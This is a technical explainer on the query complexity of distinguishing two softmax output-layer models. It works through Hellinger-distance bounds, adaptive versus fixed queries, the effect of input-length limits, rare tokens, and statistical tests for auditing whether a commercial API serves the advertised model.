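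The observer can try a fine grid of inputs when there are only two coordinates. This is infeasible with 4,096 coordinates, the smallest width among the LLaMA models mentioned earlier, because a grid of even ten values per coordinate has 10^4096 points. Gu and colleagues leave open whether an efficient algorithm can find the best input, even when A and B are nearly equal.

An observer doesn't need to find the best input. One that achieves 90 percent of the largest distance requires only about a quarter more queries. A company that wants to guarantee that outsiders need many queries has a harder job, because it must show that no allowed input separates its two models by more than some amount. The guarantee is wrong if the company's search misses an input that separates them by more than that.

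Preparing the queries may also cost money. *Identifying Intelligent Processes via Online Sequential Testing* (2026) considers an evaluator who faces one of M candidate language models and can test it with interactive tasks as well as prompts. Building an environment for such a task, or curating a family of prompts, costs money once, even if the evaluator rarely uses the result. The paper therefore treats choosing which tests to build as a separate stage before testing. In Chernoff's setting, and in the theorem for softmax models, all possible queries exist at the start and cost the same.

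### Three or more candidates

Suppose the box might also hold a third model, C, which is A with its second row changed from (0, 1) to (0, 0.8). If the observer can submit only (2, 0) and (0, 2), they have to use both to identify the model, because A and C have identical output distributions on (2, 0), and so do A and B on (0, 2).

When every input up to length √5 is allowed, a single input can separate all three models, but the best input for one pair may be a poor choice for another. The best input for telling A from B is (2.10, 0.77), but it gives an H² of only 0.0004 between A and C. The best input for telling A from C is (0.77, 2.10), which gives 0.0048, so separating A from C with the first input would take about eleven times as many queries. A compromise such as (1.58, 1.58) gives 0.0030 for both pairs.

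The two-model theorem can still be used with M candidates. The observer compares the first two candidates using their best input, keeps the winner, compares it with the third, and continues down the list. The true model has to win at most M − 1 comparisons. Let δ now be the distance between the two models that are hardest to separate, measured at their best input. If each comparison uses ln(3(M − 1))/δ² queries, the chance that the true model ever loses is at most 1/3. For the 165 models in Bruckner's study, this takes about 1,000/δ² queries in total. If one input separated every pair by at least δ, the observer could reuse the same answers for all the comparisons, and about 6.2/δ² queries would be enough.

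With many candidates, adaptive questions can save far more than a constant factor. For example, 1,024 candidates might each have a different threshold and always output "no" for questions below it and "yes" for questions above it. An adaptive observer finds the right candidate in 10 questions by asking about the middle of the remaining range each time. An observer who fixes the list in advance needs all 1,023 questions, because omitting any one would leave two neighbouring candidates with identical answers.

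Savings this large depend on how the candidates are arranged. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (2026) studies learners who choose their own questions and receive noiseless yes-or-no answers. Finding a threshold on a line takes a logarithmic number of questions, as in the example. In higher dimensions, where a flat boundary separates the "yes" region from the "no" region, the number of questions grows almost linearly.

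### When the distributions are unknown

If an evaluator suspects only that a model has changed somehow, the alternative hypothesis is a whole class of possible models. *Hypothesis Testing with Conditional Queries* (2026) examines whether such an evaluator should fix all the tests beforehand or choose later tests based on earlier responses. Its hypotheses are classes of distributions over finitely many outcomes.

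In a conditional query, the observer chooses a set of outcomes and receives a sample from the unknown distribution restricted to that set. An API that lets users block chosen tokens provides this kind of access to a softmax, because the remaining tokens keep their relative probabilities. If the observer knows both candidate distributions, the theorem applies with sets of tokens as the inputs, so repeatedly querying the set that best separates the two candidates is optimal up to constants.

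Choosing each query based on earlier answers does help when the observer wants to know whether an unknown distribution over n tokens is uniform or far from uniform. With adaptive conditional queries, the number needed does not depend on n, whereas with a fixed list it grows at least as fast as log n. The observer can draw a token from the whole distribution, which favours tokens that are too likely, and then restrict the next queries to that token and another picked at random. If the distribution is uniform, the two should come up equally often. A fixed list can't be planned around the drawn token, because the observer learns which token it is only from the first answer.

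*Tight Bounds for Equivalence Testing with Non-Adaptive Conditional Samples* (2026) analyses fixed lists of queries for the related problem of comparing two unknown distributions. Its lower bound, like the one for softmax models, compares the transcripts an observer would see in two cases. In one case the probabilities are uniform over a hidden set of outcomes, and in the other they have small random increases and decreases. A query whose set includes at most one hidden outcome provides no evidence, because the answer has the same distribution in both cases. If the set includes m ≥ 2 hidden outcomes, the query's contribution to the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, because the increases and decreases tend to cancel.

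The most useful sets therefore contain only a few hidden outcomes. An observer who doesn't know how many hidden outcomes there are can't tell how large such a set should be. A fixed list has to include sets of many sizes, and doubling from 2 up to the 32,000 tokens of a LLaMA vocabulary gives about 15 sizes.

However, adaptive questions do not always help with unknown distributions. A Pauli channel, a common model of noise in quantum computers, applies one of a fixed set of errors at random, with probabilities that the experimenter wants to learn. *Adaptivity is not helpful for Pauli channel learning* (2025) proves that adaptive strategies have no advantage over fixed ones when the experimenter can send in one half of an entangled pair and keep the other half. Measuring both halves together then reveals which error occurred. Each use of the channel therefore gives a direct sample from the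 unknown distribution, and no other input could improve on it.

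## Why unlimited inputs can make the problem trivial, and when they do not

In the first version of their paper (May 2024), Gu and colleagues justified the limit E on the length of inputs with a pair of nearly equal models that can be told apart with a single enormous input. They described the effect but did not calculate it. Unless a source is named, the formulas and numbers for this pair, and the later arguments about which other pairs behave the same way, are derived here from the softmax formula.

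### Two tokens and one input number

The models have two tokens, and the input is a single number x. For some small positive ε, the matrix A has the rows ε and 0, while B has the rows 0 and ε. On input x, A gives the logits εx and 0, and B gives the same logits in the opposite order. Token 1 therefore has probability

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−εx))

under A and 1 − s under B. The affinity of the two distributions has two equal terms:

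2√(s(1 − s)) = 2 / (e^(εx/2) + e^(−εx/2)).

The right-hand side is the hyperbolic secant of εx/2, written sech(εx/2), so

H² = 1 − sech(εx/2).

When εx is small, H² is close to (εx)²/8. As x grows, H² approaches 1, however small ε is.

For positive x, the best rule after one query is to name A if the token is 1 and B if it is 2. This rule is right with probability s = 1/(1 + e^(−εx)), whichever model is being queried. With several queries, the observer names the model that favors the token seen more often. For ε = 0.01, the results are as follows.

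| Input x | Probability of token 1 under A | H² | Queries for 2/3 success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5025 | 0.0000125 | about 7,400 |
| 10 | 0.525 | 0.00125 | about 74 |
| 100 | 0.731 | 0.113 | 1 (right 73 percent of the time) |
| 1,000 | 0.99995 | 0.987 | 1 (right 99.995 percent of the time) |

At first, each tenfold increase in x cuts the number of queries needed by a factor of a hundred. One query is enough once e^(−εx) falls to 1/2, at x = ln 2 / ε, or about 69.

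### Why the product εE matters

If we divide every weight by 100 and multiply every input by 100, the logits stay the same. A pair with ε = 0.01 and inputs up to 1 is therefore exactly as hard to separate as a pair with ε = 0.0001 and inputs up to 100. In the two-token example, H grows with x, so the best allowed input is x = E, and the observer needs about 0.74/(εE)² queries as long as εE is small. If a company announces that no weight in its new model differs from the old one by more than 0.01, this does not guarantee that an outsider will need many queries to tell the models apart unless the inputs are also limited.

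The product εE also limits how easy it can be to tell any other pair of models apart. For matrices with more columns, let ε be the largest Euclidean distance between a row of A and the matching row of B. On an input x, each logit then differs between the two models by at most ε times the length of x. Gu and colleagues prove that H² is at most a constant times (εE)².

The two-token example reaches the largest possible value. If no logit changes by more than ε‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the length of x, the ratio q_i/p_i can differ between tokens by a factor of at most e^(2ε‖x‖). Both H and TV are largest when every token's ratio lies at one end or the other of this range. Gu and colleagues worked out the maximum for that case, and with their formulas

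H² ≤ 1 − sech(ε‖x‖/2) and TV ≤ tanh(ε‖x‖/2),

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. To be right two times in three after one query, the observer needs a TV of at least 1/3, and this requires an input of length at least ln 2 / ε. So if no row changes by more than 0.01, a single query shorter than 69 is never enough, whatever the matrices are.

Gu and colleagues found the same problem in leverage score models, where the observer chooses a number to divide each row of the matrix by. In their one-column example, A has the rows 1 and 0, and B has the rows 1 and ε. If ε is 0.01 and the observer divides the second row by 0.001, that row becomes 10 in B and stays 0 in A. The probability of drawing a row is proportional to its square here, so B returns row 2 with probability 100/101 and A never returns it. Gu and colleagues rule this out by keeping the squares of the divisors between two fixed positive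 numbers.

### What a long input does to the output

Whether long inputs make a pair of softmax models easy to separate depends on which tokens end up with the highest logits. Take a direction u, meaning a vector of length 1, and submit the input tu for larger and larger t. The logit of token i is t(Au)_i. Let m be the largest of the numbers (Au)_i. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by e^(tm) gives

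p_i = e^(−t(m − (Au)_i)) / Σ_j e^(−t(m − (Au)_j)).

In the sum, each token with the highest logit (a top token) contributes exactly 1, and every other token's contribution shrinks towards 0 as t grows. The output therefore approaches a uniform distribution over the top tokens. *PENCIL* (2025), a paper on language models that reason with a short memory, proves the same limit.

Most directions have only one top token, because a tie requires two logits to be exactly equal. But ties between many tokens are possible. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) proves that a softmax layer with suitable weights can approach a uniform distribution over any chosen k tokens if its inputs have at least 2k coordinates.

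Now compare the top tokens of A and B in the same direction:

- If the models have no top token in common, H approaches 1, and one sufficiently long query is enough.
- If they share some but not all of their top tokens, H approaches a value between 0 and 1. For example, if A has two tied top tokens and B has only the first of them, H² approaches 0.29. The observer can name A if the second token appears and B otherwise, which is right at least about three-quarters of the time after two long queries.
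- If they have the same top tokens, H approaches 0, so very long inputs in that direction are useless.

The input length needed to tell two models apart depends on vocabulary size. Suppose A contains only zeros, so that all 32,000 tokens are tied on every input, and B differs only in having a first row of length 0.01. On a long enough input in the direction of that row, B almost always returns token 1, while A returns it on average once in 32,000 queries. For one query to identify the model correctly two times in three, B must return token 1 about half the time. Token 1 must then have about as much weight as the other 31,999 tokens combined, which takes an input of length ln(32,000)/0.01, or about 1,040, compared with 69 in the two-token example.

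### The directions in which two models disagree

In the three-token example, the row for "yes" is (1, 0) in A and (0.8, 0) in B, and the row for "no" is (0, 1) in both. When both coordinates of the input are positive, A's top token is "yes" if the first coordinate is larger than the second, and B's is "yes" only if 0.8 times the first is larger than the second. For inputs in directions between (1, 1) and (1, 0.8), such as (1, 0.9), A's top token is "yes" and B's is "no". The direction (2, 1) is outside this range, and both models' top token there is "yes".

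| Length of input | H² in direction (2, 1) | H² in direction (1, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.24 | 0.0047 | 0.0034 |
| 6.71 | 0.0144 | 0.030 |
| 22.4 | 0.0009 | 0.27 |
| 44.7 | 0.000003 | 0.63 |

For the shortest inputs in the table, (2, 1) is the better direction. At length 10, an observer can identify the model correctly 68 percent of the time with one query in direction (1, 0.9), whereas similar accuracy took about 20 queries when inputs could be no longer than 2.24. At length 44.7, one query in direction (1, 0.9) raises the accuracy to about 97 percent, while an observer using (2, 1) would need about 110,000 queries to be correct two-thirds of the time.

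Most small weight changes create such a wedge. Consider two tokens, and let w be the first token's row in A minus the second's. A gives the two tokens equal logits in every direction u where w·u = 0. In B, the difference between the rows is w + εm for some vector m, so the logits are equal where (w + εm)·u = 0. Unless m is a multiple of w, these two boundaries differ, and A and B rank the two tokens in opposite order in the directions between them. If no third token has a higher logit there, a long enough input in one of these directions separates the models with one query.

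The required length is of the order of 1/ε. For an input of length 1 between the two boundaries, A's preference for one token and B's preference for the other add up to only ε|m·u|. In the middle of the wedge, each model's preference is half of that. Multiplying the input by t multiplies both preferences by t, so one query is right two times in three at a length of about

2 ln 2 / (ε|m·u|).

This gives 9.3 for the three-token example. For every pair, the input must have length at least ln 2 / ε, so an input much shorter than 1/ε could not work.

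The wedge is also narrow, covering 6.3 of the 360 degrees in the three-token example. In all other directions, the two models have the same top tokens. If the first row of B were (0.99, 0) instead of (0.8, 0), the wedge would cover 0.3 degrees, and the input would need a length of about 200 for one query to suffice. An observer who knows both matrices can calculate the wedge's boundaries and choose an input between them, but long inputs in random directions would almost always miss the wedge.

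### Why most long inputs destroy the signal

Outside the wedge, making an input longer has two opposing effects. It magnifies the difference between the models' logits, but it also makes both models more certain of the same token. Suppose that on an input of length 1, the top token's logit exceeds the runner-up's by g under A, and that the weight change alters this lead by a much smaller amount c. On an input of length t, the runner-up has a probability of about e^(−gt), provided this is small and the other tokens are further behind. A small-change approximation of H² then gives

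H² ≈ c²t²e^(−gt) / 8.

The factor t² grows as the input gets longer, but the exponential eventually shrinks much faster. H² peaks at about 0.07(c/g)² when t = 2/g. With longer inputs, the observer sees the same token almost every time under either model.

The best length therefore depends on the direction. Directions closer to a boundary have a smaller lead g, so their best inputs are longer and their peaks in H² are higher. This is why the best direction changes as the limit E rises. In the three-token example, the best input at a limit of √5 is (2.10, 0.77), well outside the wedge. As the limit grows, the best input moves towards the wedge and then into it.

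Saturation of this kind also occurs in more complicated networks. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) proves a theorem about classifiers built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Under a mild condition, scaling up almost any input drives the probability of one class towards 1. The theorem requires inputs of unlimited size, so it does not directly apply to images, whose pixel values lie in a fixed range.

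Scaling up a softmax's input has the same effect as lowering its temperature. Chauvin and colleagues prove that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal from a small weight change vanishes if the input has a single top token. But on border inputs, where two or more tokens tie for the top, the signal grows without limit for almost every such change.

### Changes that long inputs cannot expose

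Some pairs of models have no wedge. The simplest case is B = (1 + η)A, where every weight, and therefore every logit, grows by the same small fraction η. The order of the tokens never changes, so the two models have the same top tokens in every direction. The lead g changes by c = ηg, so the ratio c/g is η in every direction and approaching a boundary brings no advantage.

The calculation is exact enough to find the best input when A has the rows 1 and 0 and x is a single number. Let s = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) be the probability of token 1 under A. Under B, the logit of token 1 is higher by ηx, which raises its probability by about ηx·s(1 − s). For a small change in probabilities, H² is about one-eighth of the sum of each squared change divided by the original probability, so

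H² ≈ η²x²s(1 − s) / 8.

H² peaks at about 0.055η², when x ≈ 2.4. The table below shows how many queries an observer needs when η is 0.01.

| Input x | Queries for 2/3 success |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 38,000 |
| 2.4 | about 17,000 |
| 5 | about 46,000 |
| 10 | about 1.7 million |
| 20 | about 10 billion |

Removing the limit on inputs does not help here. An observer who can submit any number should still submit 2.4, and would still need about 17,000 queries.

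Statisticians see this pattern when they design experiments for logistic regression, which models the probability of a yes-or-no outcome with a two-token softmax. To fit a straight line, the standard best design takes half its measurements at each end of the permitted range. *Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (2015) explains that the best design for logistic regression avoids the ends once the range is large enough. Measurements there would nearly always give the outcome the experimenter already expected.

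A larger vocabulary can make a scaled copy easier, but not trivial, to detect. Suppose A has a first row of 1 and 31,999 rows of 0. For η = 0.01, the best input is about 10.8, and about 270 queries are enough. At that input, token 1 has a logit far above the others but only about 60 percent of the probability, so a small change in scale shifts a noticeable amount of probability between token 1 and the rest.

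A fixed vocabulary limits how much any input can help the observer tell the models apart. For small η, H² is about η²/8 times the variance of the logits under the model's own output distribution. A token's logit differs from ln p_i by the same amount for every token, so this variance equals the variance of ln p_i, which is at most the sum of p_i(ln p_i)² over all tokens. Each term is at most about 0.54, so with n tokens the variance is at most about 0.54n on every input, however long. The number of queries the observer needs therefore grows as 1/η² as η shrinks, even with no limit on the inputs.

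*Manifold Trajectories in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) points out that multiplying all logits by a factor is equivalent to dividing the temperature by the same factor. A provider who only lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.99 would therefore create almost exactly the kind of pair in the table.

Long inputs also fail to expose changes to a token that never has the highest logit. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) call such tokens unargmaxable in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*. If we plot each row of the matrix as a point, a token is unargmaxable when its point lies inside the convex hull of the others, because in every direction some other token then has a higher logit.

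Suppose three tokens have the rows 1, 0 and −1. The middle token never has the highest logit on its own, because the first token's logit is higher when x is positive and the third's is higher when x is negative. If the middle row is 0.01 in B instead of 0, both models still have the same top token for either sign of x. The best input is again about 2.4, and the observer needs about 17,000 queries even if input size is unlimited.

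This exception seems to be rare in practice. Grivas and colleagues checked 7 language models and 143 translation models, and found unargmaxable tokens in only 13 of the translation models. Those tokens were mostly infrequent and noisy vocabulary entries. So for nearly every token in the models they tested, some input makes that token the most probable.

The softmax models considered so far have no bias, a fixed number that some output layers add to each token's logit. If B is identical to A except that ε is added to one token's bias, that token's logit differs by ε on every input, however large the input is. H² is therefore at most about ε²/32 on any input, so for ε = 0.01 the observer needs at least about 30,000 queries.

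A bias also changes which inputs can make a token the most probable. Grivas and colleagues show that without a bias, each region of inputs that produces a given ranking of tokens extends to infinity, so any token that can be the most probable can be so on arbitrarily large inputs. With a bias, some of these regions are bounded. A token might then be the most probable only on inputs of moderate size, and an observer who submitted only very large inputs would miss this.

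## How the count depends on the two weight matrices

Finding δ for the 1/δ² law requires a search over inputs, so it would be easier to compute the query count directly from the matrices A and B. Gu and colleagues show that this is partly possible. The largest change in any row gives a lower bound on the number of queries for every pair of models, but no upper bound, because some large changes barely affect the output. For small changes, they give a formula for the count itself, which also depends on which rows change and how likely their tokens are.

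### The minimum number of queries

Telling the models apart takes Ω(1/(ε²E²)) queries, where ε is the largest distance between a row of A and the matching row of B, and E is the limit on the length of inputs.

On an allowed input, each logit differs between the two models by at most εE. The proof therefore only has to show that two softmax distributions are close if their corresponding logits differ by at most some amount h. Gu and colleagues prove a lemma showing that H² = O(h²) in this case.

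In the lemma's basic case, the logits of some group of tokens all rise by h and the others stay the same. Let w be the group's total probability before the change. The affinity of the two distributions is then

1 − H² = (w·e^(h/2) + 1 − w) / √(w·e^h + 1 − w).

If the group is empty or contains every token, the affinity is 1 and nothing has changed. The affinity is smallest when w = 1/(1 + e^(h/2)), which is slightly below one half. The change then lifts the group's probability from w to 1 − w, and

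H² = 1 − sech(h/4),

which is about h²/32 for small h. No other group of tokens gives a larger value.

Now suppose the logits rise by different amounts between 0 and h. We can make the change in stages. We raise all the logits together until the one with the smallest rise reaches its final value, then hold that logit fixed and raise the rest until the next one reaches its final value, and so on. Each stage is the basic case. Since 1 − sech(u) is never more than u²/2, a stage that raises logits by s moves the distribution by a Hellinger distance of at most s/(4√2). Hellinger distances obey the triangle inequality, so the stages together move it by at most h/(4√2).

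If some logits rise and others fall, Gu and colleagues compare both models with an intermediate distribution whose logit for each token is the larger of the two models' logits. Each model is within h/(4√2) of this distribution, so H² between the two models is at most h²/8.

Setting h = εE gives δ² ≤ ε²E²/8. Any procedure needs at least about 0.06/δ² queries when δ is small, so it needs at least about 0.47/(ε²E²). The two-token example with rows ε and 0 took about 0.74/(ε²E²) queries, so this bound cannot be improved much. With ε = 0.1 and E = 1, the bound is about 47 queries and the example takes about 74.

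*Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proves that no token's probability changes by more than half the largest change in any logit, whatever the size of the vocabulary. If no logit changes by more than 0.1, no probability changes by more than 0.05. This bound alone would not prove the lemma, because the rare-heads coins differ by only 0.01 and are still fairly easy to tell apart. The lemma also relies on the fact that changing each logit by at most h multiplies each probability by a factor between e^(−2h) and e^(2h), so a small logit change cannot turn a nearly impossible token into one that appears once in a hundred queries.

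### Large changes that are hard to detect

The number of queries needed has no matching maximum in terms of ε. If B is A with the same vector added to every row, then every logit rises by the same amount on any given input, and the softmax cancels the rise. No number of queries can then tell the models apart, even if the rows of the two matrices are a million units apart. Gu and colleagues suggest requiring A and B to have the same column sums, which rules out this kind of shift.

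Adding the same vector to every row has no effect on the model's outputs, so we can also subtract a shared vector from the row changes before measuring ε. The best vector to subtract is the center of the smallest ball that contains all the row changes, and the lower bound then holds with the ball's radius in place of ε. If only one row changes, by a vector of length ε, the radius is ε/2 and the lower bound on the number of queries becomes four times as large.

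Gu and colleagues consider rare tokens a more important obstacle. In their example, A contains only zeros, so each of the n tokens has probability 1/n on every input, and B differs from A only in its first row, which has length ε. The best allowed input has length E and points along that row, which raises the first token's logit by εE. Putting w = 1/n into the affinity formula gives, for small εE and large n,

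H² ≈ ε²E²/(8n).

The count therefore grows as n/(ε²E²). With n = 100,000, E = 1 and ε = 0.1, 1/H² is about 80 million. The observer has to tell whether a token appears on average once or about 1.1 times per 100,000 queries. After 7 million queries, the expected number of appearances is 70 under A and 77 under B, a difference just about large enough for the observer to be right two times in three. The minimum calculated from the row distance was 47 queries, or 190 after removing the shared shift.

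Real vocabularies contain tokens that may behave like this. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) presents automated methods for finding tokens that rarely or never occurred in a model's training data. According to *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026), such tokens arise because developers build the vocabulary from one body of text and train the model on another, so a token common in the first can be scarce in the second. Training a model to predict text tends to lower the probability of tokens that never appear in that text. If an update changed only the output rows of such tokens, sampling on most inputs would give almost no evidence of the change.

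### The formula for small changes

To get a formula for the count, Gu and colleagues write B = A + εM, where M gives the pattern of the change and ε gives its size. Suppose no row of M is longer than 1. On an input x, the logit of token i changes by ε(Mx)_i.

Suppose we draw a token i from A's output distribution at x. Let ν be the largest variance of (Mx)_i over all allowed inputs x. The theorem is that, for fixed A and M and small enough ε, the query count is Θ(1/(ε²ν)).

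The variance appears because only differences between logit changes matter. Let d_i be the amount by which (Mx)_i exceeds its average under A's output distribution. For small ε, the softmax formula gives

q_i ≈ p_i(1 + εd_i), and so √q_i ≈ √p_i(1 + εd_i/2).

Substituting this into the definition of H² gives

H² = ½ Σ (√q_i − √p_i)² ≈ ½ Σ p_i ε²d_i²/4 = (ε²/8) Σ p_i d_i².

The last sum is the variance of (Mx)_i. H² is therefore about ε²ν/8 on the input where this variance is largest, and the 1/δ² law then gives upper and lower bounds on the number of queries.

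The paper's proof has 1/2 instead of 1/8 because it drops the factor of 1/2 that comes from the square root. Its concluding summary gives the count as Θ(ε⁻²ν), with ν in the numerator instead of the denominator. Neither error affects the order stated in the formal theorems.

We can check the formula on the three-token example, where the first row changes from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0). Here ε is 0.2, and the only nonzero row of M is (−1, 0). With inputs up to length √5, ν is about 0.89, so the formula gives a largest H² of 0.0045, compared with a true value of 0.0048.

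Chauvin and colleagues arrive at the same variance for complete language models, where the change can be anywhere in the network. For a single prompt and a small change, they show that the error of the best test depends on the number of queries times the variance of the logit changes, divided by τ², where τ is the temperature. Their result also gives the constant that Θ leaves out. At temperature 1, the best test needs about 0.74/(ε²ν) queries, or roughly 0.09/H², to be right two times in three.

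### How the same row change can cost 74 queries or 7 million

The following table compares four changes to an all-zero matrix A, with 100,000 tokens, 4,096 columns and E = 1. Each row that changes does so by a vector of length 0.1.

| Change | ν | 1/H² | Queries for 2/3 success |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same vector added to every row | 0 | infinite | no number is enough |
| One row altered | 0.00001 | 80 million | about 7 million |
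| Every row altered in its own random direction | 0.00035 | 2.3 million | about 210,000 |
| Every row's first entry raised or lowered at random | about 1 | 800 | about 74 |

When A is zero, all tokens are equally likely on every input, so ν equals E² times the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of M's rows. This eigenvalue is the variance of the rows along the direction in which they vary most.

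The last two changes alter every row by the same length, but the counts differ by a factor of about 2,800. In the last case, the input (1, 0, …, 0) picks up the whole change to every row. In the other, the changes point in random directions across 4,096 columns, so any one input picks up only a small part of most of them. Gu and colleagues use an example like the last case, with random numbers in M's first column, to show that ν can be as large as order E².

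Changing more rows can also make the models harder to tell apart. Adding one shared vector of length 0.1 to half the rows gives a 1/H² of 3,200. Adding it to the other half too makes the models identical.

### Inputs that make the altered token likely

When A is the zero matrix, a change to one row is hard to detect because no input can make the altered token more likely under A. For other choices of A, some inputs may make it more likely. If the altered token has probability p under A, the variance on input x is p(1 − p) times the square of the token's value in Mx. For a given value, this variance is largest when p is one half.

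Suppose that only token 1 has a nonzero row in A, and that B lengthens that row by 0.1. With 100,000 tokens and E = 1, the longest allowed input in the direction of that row gives the following results.

| Length of token 1's row in A | Probability of token 1 under A | 1/H² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00001 | 80 million |
| 5 | 0.0015 | 540,000 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 5,400 |
| 11.5 | 0.50 | 3,200 |

A change of the same size is 25,000 times easier to detect when the row has length 11.5 than when the row is all zeros.

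The input must also align with the change. If the row has length 11.5 but B changes it in a perpendicular direction, an input along the row makes the token likely but doesn't help distinguish the models. The best input then lies between the two directions, and 1/H² is about 22,000 instead of 3,200.

Whether a suitable input is allowed depends on E and on the lengths of A's rows. If no row is longer than R, all logits lie between −RE and RE, and no token can have a probability above

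1 / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−2RE)).

With a vocabulary of 100,000, a token can have a probability of one half only if RE is at least 5.8. If R and E are both 1, no token's probability can exceed 0.000074. In that case, changing a single row of A by 0.1 gives a 1/H² of at least about 11 million, whatever the other rows are.

An observer could look for a suitable input by adapting a search that Grivas and colleagues designed to find inputs that give a chosen token the highest logit. The search starts with the token's own row as the input. If another token has a higher logit, the search reflects the input across the boundary where the two logits are equal. It repeats this until the chosen token has the highest logit or the search reaches its step limit.

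However, a token can rank first without having a high probability. In a model without biases, shortening an input leaves the ranking of the tokens unchanged but brings their probabilities closer together, so on a very short input the top token may have a probability barely above 1/n. Grivas and colleagues also let each coordinate range from −100 to 100 in their exact check, which allows inputs as long as 3,200 in a model with 1,024 columns. An observer with a smaller E may be unable to make the same tokens likely.

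### How small the change must be

Gu and colleagues fix A, M and the input limit before letting ε shrink, and they do not say how small ε has to be. The abstract's O(ε⁻²) count also describes what happens as a particular change shrinks, and is not a maximum for every pair of matrices whose rows differ by ε.

One altered row in a zero matrix shows how the formula can fail. The table gives 1/H² for 100,000 tokens.

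| εE | From the formula | Exact |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80 million | 76 million |
| 1 | 800,000 | 475,000 |
| 5 | 32,000 | 1,600 |
| 10 | 8,000 | 11 |

The formula uses only the token probabilities under A, where token 1 has a probability of one in 100,000. When εE is 10, token 1 has a probability of 0.18 under B, so the observer soon sees it if the box holds B. The formula does not account for this and overestimates the number of queries by a factor of more than 700.

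We can find out when the formula is safe by writing the affinity in another way. Let F(z) = ln Σ exp(z_i), the logarithm of the sum by which the softmax divides. If the two models produce the lists of logits a and b, then

−ln(1 − H²) = (F(a) + F(b))/2 − F((a + b)/2).

*The Burbea-Rao and Bhattacharyya centroids* (2010) gives the general form of this identity for exponential families, a class of distributions that includes the softmax. The right-hand side measures how much F curves between a and b. At each point on the straight path between them, this curvature is the variance of the logit changes under the softmax distribution at that point. The right-hand side equals one-eighth of a weighted average of this variance along the path. The formula ε²ν/8 replaces that average with the variance at A's end of the path.

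The replacement is accurate if the variance changes little along the path. Let r be the difference between the largest and smallest logit changes. The variance can grow or shrink by a factor of at most e^r between A and B, because its rate of change is never more than r times the variance. If no row of M is longer than 1, r is at most 2εE. With εE = 0.1, the formula for the largest H² is therefore within about 22 percent of the true value, for any vocabulary size and any matrix A. With εE = 1, it is only guaranteed to be within a factor of about seven. For larger changes, an observer should calculate H² directly from the two matrices.

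### The comparison with leverage score models

Gu and colleagues prove similar results for leverage score models, whose inputs divide the rows of A and must also stay within limits. Multiplying A on the right by any invertible matrix leaves the output of these models unchanged, so no query can detect it. For small changes of the form A + εM, the count is again Θ(1/(ε²ν)), where ν is a different variance. The general lower bound is weaker. It measures the change in each row by the change in the row's outer product with itself, which for a one-column matrix is the change in the squared entry. If these changes add up to at most ε, the bound is only of order 1/ε, with constants that depend on A and on the limits on the divisors. Gu and colleagues ask whether it could be improved to 1/ε². A version of their one-column example shows that it cannot without further assumptions. Let A have the rows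 1 and 0, and let B have the rows 1 and √ε, so that the squared entries change by ε in total. If both divisors are 1, B returns the second row with probability of about ε and A never returns it. H² is then about ε/2, so on the order of 1/ε queries are enough, as with the rare-heads coins.

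## Checking deployed models with ordinary prompts

The likelihood-ratio test and the 1/δ² law both require complete descriptions of two models, but an API customer has at most a description of the advertised model and doesn't know what the provider might be serving instead. Since 2024, researchers who audit commercial APIs have used ordinary prompts to work on this harder problem.

### What it costs not to know the alternative

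Detecting a total variation distance of ε from a known reference distribution over n outcomes takes about √n/ε² samples in the worst case. The factor √n arises because the observer doesn't know which outcomes have changed.

Suppose the reference model gives each of 32,000 tokens the same probability, and the served model makes a random half of them 20 percent more likely and the other half 20 percent less likely. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.1. An observer who knows which half became more likely can count how often the sampled tokens fall in that half. They do so 50 percent of the time under the reference model and 60 percent under the served model. About 19 queries are enough to identify the model correctly two times in three.

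An observer who doesn't know which half gained has to look for repeated tokens. Two samples match with probability 1 in 32,000 under the reference and 4 percent more often under the served model. With 5,500 queries there are about 15 million pairs of samples, so the observer expects about 473 matches under the reference and 492 under the served model. The standard deviation is about 22, so the difference of 19 is just large enough to tell the models apart with probability 2/3. In general, after m queries the extra matches are proportional to ε²m²/n and the standard deviation to m/√n, so the two become comparable when m is about √n/ε².

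In other cases, the observer can only sample from the reference, for example when comparing an API's replies this month with last month's. Chan, Valiant and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, proved that the observer then needs on the order of n^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) or √n/ε² samples, whichever is larger. The first is larger when ε is above n^(−1/4), or about 0.07 for 32,000 tokens. The observer needs the extra samples because they no longer know which tokens are common, and so can't predict how many repeats to expect.

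*Which Distribution Distances are Sublinearly Testable?* (Daskalakis, Kamath and Wright, 2017) derives the corresponding numbers for Hellinger distance. The table shows how many samples an observer needs, up to constant factors, to detect a total variation distance of ε or a Hellinger distance of δ.

| What the observer knows | Samples to detect TV of ε | Samples to detect H of δ |
|---|---|---|
| Both distributions | between 1/ε and 1/ε² | 1/δ² |
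| Only the reference | √n/ε² | √n/δ² |
| Neither | larger of n^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) and √n/ε² | smaller of n^(3/4)/δ² and n^(2/3)/δ^(8/3) |

With 32,000 tokens, not knowing the alternative model can multiply the 1/H² count by about 180, and knowing neither the alternative nor the reference can multiply it by about 2,400. No finite number of samples is enough if the observer measures the difference by Kullback–Leibler divergence, because an outcome too rare to appear in the samples can make the divergence large.

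Lowering the error probability substantially takes only a moderate increase in samples. According to *Optimal Identity Testing with High Probability* (2017), testing against a known reference with error probability β takes on the order of (√(n ln(1/β)) + ln(1/β))/ε² samples. For n = 32,000 tokens, lowering β from one in three to one in a million multiplies this expression by less than four, whereas the majority-vote formula quoted earlier would require 253 separate runs.

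### Why real tests need fewer samples

With longer replies, the worst case requires too many queries to be practical. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so there are about 10^255 possible replies of 50 tokens, and even the square root of that number is far more queries than anyone could send.

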